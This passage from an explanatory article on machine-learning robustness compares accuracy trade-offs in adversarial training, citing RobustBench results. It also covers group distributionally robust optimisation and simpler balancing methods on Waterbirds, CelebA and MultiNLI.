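Zhang and colleagues illustrate the choice with points on a line whose labels alternate in strips of width $r$. A perfect classifier makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker can make it fail at every point. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. A small $w$ favours the perfect classifier, and a large $w$ favours the constant one.

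Their results on real images were:

| Weight $w$ | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, under attack | Digits, standard | Digits, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered standard accuracy by 4.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by about 18. Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 6. On handwritten digits there was hardly any trade-off. These results help a developer choose a weight, but they only describe the trade-offs that one method can achieve with one network.

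### Current accuracies

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a score if a stronger attack succeeds. Its CIFAR-10 results include:

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (2018) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES (2019) | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Mixture of ordinary and robust networks (2024) | 95.2% | 69.7% |
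| Top entry (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the top model on 300 million additional synthetic images. The newest entries date from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists that model first. On CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, the best entry reaches only 75.2% average accuracy and 42.7% worst-case accuracy.

The ordinary network in the table is less accurate than the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where an ordinary result existed for exactly the same architecture, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. These averages include models from as early as 2018. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 5.9 points less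 accurate than the best ordinary classifier.

Newer methods continue to improve the balance between standard accuracy and accuracy under attack. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a higher mean of the two than nine earlier methods on CIFAR-100. The mean weights them equally, which may not suit every application.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes to predict how accurate larger ones could be under attack. They estimate that this accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 advanced chips. In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the attack had made roughly one in ten look like something else. An image changed that much is a poor test of whether a classifier is robust. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*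 (2018) had made a similar objection to the example of Tsipras and colleagues, arguing that its attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples.

### Rare groups

A classifier can also fail on unchanged images of an unusual kind. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training images the background matches the bird, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show waterbirds on land. CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, has a similar imbalance when the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men.

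Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathrm{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of images in group $g$. This is distributionally robust optimisation over every possible mixture of the groups, since the most damaging mixture contains only the worst group.

The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, and the weights add up to 1. For each training image, it raises the weight of that image's group,

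$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{s\,\ell(\theta;x,y)},$$

rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and then adjusts the network,

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-t\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are step sizes. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 2 and 0.5, with $s=0.1$. After one image from each, the weights are 0.54 and 0.46. If the losses stayed the same for 20 such rounds, the first group's weight would reach 0.95. In practice, that group's loss falls as its mistakes count for more in training, and the weights shift again. Sagawa and colleagues found this gradual adjustment more stable than switching to the worst group at every step. The adjustment added less than 5% to the training time.

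### When every training loss is near zero

With standard settings, group DRO had no effect on CelebA. Both it and ordinary training classified nearly every training image correctly, so the loss was close to zero in every group and there was little to gain from minimising the worst group's loss instead of the average. On test images, both methods classified only 41.1% of the worst group correctly. The networks had fitted the few training images of that group without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

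A stronger penalty on large parameters prevents the network from fitting everything. It then has to make some errors in training, and the objective determines where:

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, standard penalty | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
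| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty, size adjustment | 93.7% | 90.5% | 93.4% | 87.8% |

With the strong penalty, ordinary training sacrificed accuracy on the rare groups. On the worst group of Waterbirds, it reached only 35.7% even on the training images, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Stopping training early had a similar effect. The paper describes the two methods as performing similarly under standard settings, but on Waterbirds group DRO's worst-group accuracy was already 17 points higher. The group weights used earlier in training evidently still affect the final model, even when the training loss is near zero.

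The size adjustment adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ images, because small groups usually do worse on new images than in training. At $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the largest group.

### Simpler methods

Sagawa and colleagues also tried sampling every group equally often. After separate tuning, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. They also show that fixed weights can't always replace the minimax objective. In a two-point example with a non-convex loss, every choice of weights leads to a worst loss of 1, although a worst loss of 0.6 is possible. For the same reason, minimising a weighted sum can't find points on the non-convex part of a Pareto front.

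In practice, simple balancing came close. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tuned each method with 50 random combinations of settings. Their worst-group accuracies include results on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
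|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% |
| Discarding images or sentences until groups are equal | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% |

Discarding data was about seven times faster than group DRO, although for Waterbirds it meant training on only 224 images. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can help when the data have heavy tails.

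Ordinary training also did much better than in 2019, when its tuned worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 47.8%. Much of group DRO's apparent advantage on images had therefore come from comparing it with a weak baseline. But the settings for every method in the table were chosen using group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged over four datasets, fell by about 16 points for ordinary training and 15 for group DRO.

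Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that ordinary networks had already learned most of the features they needed. One network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on Waterbirds, but 93.7% when the same birds appeared on a plain grey background. It could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. Retraining only that layer on a small balanced set matched or beat the best existing methods. The approach depends on the network having learned the right features, and networks did this less reliably when a very simple misleading feature matched the label in every training image.

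Recent comparisons disagree about which method is best. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that its own method had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO generally corrected more errors than retraining the last layer, but took longer. On one artificial dataset, group DRO raised accuracy on the rare groups from almost zero to about 50% but lowered it on the common ones.

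Results also depend heavily on the training set-up. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) retrained only the last layer for Waterbirds and CelebA, using features from a deliberately simple training set-up. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% with ordinary training, and the averages for robust methods ranged from 63% to 95%.

### What caused the lost accuracy

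For small input changes, most of the early loss in standard accuracy came from the training method, the amount of data and the size of the networks. The 2024 model at the top of the leaderboard has higher standard accuracy and higher accuracy under attack than the 2018 model, on the same test images and with the same limit on changes, so the images themselves did not force the 2018 compromise. Adversarial training had lowered the 2018 model's standard accuracy by 7.6 points relative to the leaderboard's ordinary network, and the 2024 model recovered 6.5 of those points.

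It is still 5.8 points behind the best ordinary classifiers. A conflict like the one Tsipras and colleagues describe could explain part of that gap, but so could the limits of current training, and the evidence so far isn't enough to distinguish the two. The objective does limit accuracy under attack, because it counts an answer as wrong even when the attack has changed what people see in the image.

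When some groups are rare, the worst-case objective itself probably lowers average accuracy. The background of a Waterbirds image is a useful clue when it matches the bird 95% of the time, but a classifier has to ignore it to do well on the exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues trained and tested a network on birds without backgrounds, and it was right at least 95.5% of the time for both kinds of bird. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, average accuracy was 97.0% with ordinary training and 93.5% with group DRO. As a rough estimate, ignoring the background therefore explains at most about 1.5 of the 3.5 points lost. The other 2 points or more come from the training method and the shortage of unusual examples, although a plain background may also make birds easier to recognise.

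Later methods haven't recovered those points. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists group DRO at 92.7% on average and 90.6% for the worst group. A table in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 92.9% and 91.7% for a method that needs no group labels for its training images. No similar estimate is possible for CelebA, where group DRO lowered average accuracy by 2 points, because removing a person's sex from a photograph is harder than removing a background.

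Whether the loss in average accuracy matters depends on where the classifier will be used. If the mix of groups changes but the images within each group stay similar, group DRO's average accuracy on Waterbirds can't fall below its worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, while the ordinary network's average could fall to 63.7%.
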